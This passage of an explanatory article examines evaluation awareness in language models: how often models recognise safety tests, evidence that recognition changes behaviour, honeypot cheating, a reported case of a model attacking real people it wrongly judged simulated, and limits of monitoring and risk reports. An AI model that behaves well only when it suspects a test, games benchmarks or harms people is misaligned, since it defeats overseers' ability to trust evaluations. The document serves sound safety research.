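Testers can also choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. Someone who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava proves a second bound for testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, but it is much weaker, at about 0.00002 in this example. Its proof scatters the triggers among the inputs as if at random, so no method of choosing inputs beats guessing. Triggers scattered that way would on average be as rare in use as in the test, so missing them matters little. To get a trigger that is common in use but that no practical search can find, Srivastava assumes that whoever supplies the real inputs holds a cryptographic key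 that the tester lacks. No such key hides snow or toxic messages, so a tester with enough imagination could find them.

These results are about worst cases. As Srivastava acknowledges, they don't imply that models trained in the usual way have such triggers, and they assume that the unsafe model gives no hint of the problem on any other input. That assumption may not hold in practice, just as a car that fails in snow would probably also do a little worse in sleet. Researchers have deliberately built language models with hidden triggers, which shows that such models are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

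For safety tests, the most troublesome trigger would be real use. If a model could always distinguish tests from real use and misbehaved only in real use, e would be 0 and d would be 1, so the minimum error would be L/4 no matter how many tests the developer ran.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, look for it in the model's activations, or ask the model directly. The measured rate varies with the method and the test, so it means little unless both are reported.

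The highest recent figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examined several models before their release for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean the model concluded each time that it was being evaluated, but a model that raises the question nearly every time could act on the answer.

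Rates were far lower not long ago. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models trained by trial and error. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

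Chinese models have also become better at recognising safety tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI on a set of fictional scenarios from Anthropic in which something threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near the American level within a few months, which Neo Research attributes to a general rise in ability. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%. Because these scenarios are so widely known, models may recognise them more easily than they would a new test.

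The rate doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have written about them less.

A model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized". *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes earlier work in which Anthropic translated Claude models' activations into text. In a scenario about blackmail, the translation for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model thought the situation was contrived, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. Unwritten suspicion of this kind appeared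 in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use.

The last of those figures is the most troubling. If a model suspects a test mostly during actual tests, its suspicion helps it distinguish them from real conversations, and it could behave differently in each. A model that suspected a test everywhere would treat both alike, so its test results would still carry over to real use.

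A model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied separately how often models raise the possibility unprompted and how well they can distinguish tests from real use. In a later round of tests, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably make this distinction when asked. So a model that rarely raises the possibility may still be able to tell the difference if it has a reason to.

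### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test biases the result only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of answers when it takes a situation to be real and in 0.1% when it takes it to be a test. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 1% of real use for a test. Its misbehaviour rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19% in tests and 0.01 × 0.1% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 0.99%, in use. The test therefore understates the rate in use by a factor of about five. If the model misbehaved in 1% of answers in both situations, the test would give the right rate even if the model recognised every test.

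cheema (2026) calls this second property evaluation invariance in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may point out that it may be in a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real.

Anthropic's published figures don't settle whether Claude does so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had an AI investigator examine the model's activations during automated safety audits, and a second model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Read literally, these scores mean that awareness of the test affected what the model did. But as cheema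 points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested are more informative. Hobbhahn describes work in which removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. A model that recognises a test would then look better behaved than it is. In a post about work with Apollo Research, OpenAI likewise says that awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend).

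A small experiment on two Claude models supports the same conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a honeypot, a staged task with an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

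Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws. The low rates, which at first suggested that Anthropic had largely solved the problem, may therefore partly reflect how easily the model recognised honeypots. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line was also the one that had looked most revealing in earlier tests, so other wordings might have less effect.

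OpenAI's largest published comparison found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests understated how safe they were.

Hsu and Arnesen think the cause is the objective a model infers for the test. The gap was largest for the models whose reasoning most often included a wrong objective. For example, a model that treats a test of caution as a test of persistence might continue past a warning that it would stop at in real work. In an experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite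 directions.

This may explain why adding one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line said that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, so it revealed that there was a test and hinted at its purpose. If this explanation is right, a developer who reports only how often a model notices a test leaves out something more important, which is what the model takes the test to measure.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm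 real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that does harm whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will eventually mistake a real situation for one. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may not behave well elsewhere.

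Specialists disagree about how much honeypots can show, which matters because developers rely on such tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. This was one of the main disagreements in AISI's interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*.

### Making tests harder to recognise

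One response is to build tests that look more like real use. AISI did this by extending Petri, Anthropic's free software for alignment tests, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone. Williams and colleagues pursue a similar aim with deployment simulation, which starts from real users' conversations.

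Small details can reveal that a situation is a test, such as a simulated file system with no clutter or a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. Testers can fix such faults once they notice them, but they have no complete list of the signals a model might use. A commenter in the discussion of *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* gives the example of a developer who forgets to include dates a year in the future. Every test then takes place before a certain date and all later use after it, so the date alone distinguishes testing from use.

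This is Srivastava's problem again, with the date as the trigger. Even if no model treats the date as a sign that it is being tested, a realistic test may leave out conditions that become common after release. Making a test more convincing does not necessarily make it more representative, and can make the missing conditions harder to notice.

### Evidence from real use and from inside the model

Monitoring a model after release avoids the mismatch, because the developer can sample from D_use. The rule of three still applies, but users of a popular model quickly produce millions of conversations. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

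Monitoring detects a failure only once it has begun, which is too late if the harm is immediate and can't be undone. Monitors can also miss failures. AISI reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, though it still considers monitoring useful.

Some of the worst failures could also occur before the public can use a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that interferes with the training of its successor inside the company. Outside testers have usually received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness among the reasons this isn't enough, and wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

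A model's activations can provide evidence, independent of what it writes, about whether it recognises a test. A developer can use them to find the tests that the model seemed not to recognise, and check whether it behaved worse in those. If it did, the overall test result is probably too favourable. The comparison is imperfect because a model may also be less likely to recognise tests that are easier or give it less incentive to misbehave, and researchers can still explain only a small part of what happens inside large models.

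Srivastava's mathematics supports the general idea. A tester can estimate the risk using a probe that detects whether a model is in its triggered state, even if the probe makes mistakes, by correcting for them in the same way as for an unreliable grader's. But the calculation also needs a sample of inputs from D_use. A developer with only test inputs can learn that a model has a triggered state, if the tests produce it, but not how often users will trigger it.

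### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to combine all these kinds of evidence in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In one part, it argues that the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe is low. Among other claims, it says that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that remained.

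Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their behaviour. But earlier models can be a poor guide to a new one, and a model that recognises the tests can distort their results. In the report, Anthropic separately addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and argues that the expected harm from it is low.

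Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, models might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Such misalignment has a trigger that is rare in testing.

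In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of this part of the report. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

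METR's review was fairly brief. It relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

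A judgement that relies on a model's capabilities being limited has to be made again for each stronger model. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If tests would probably miss a higher risk, finding none is only weak evidence that the risk is low.
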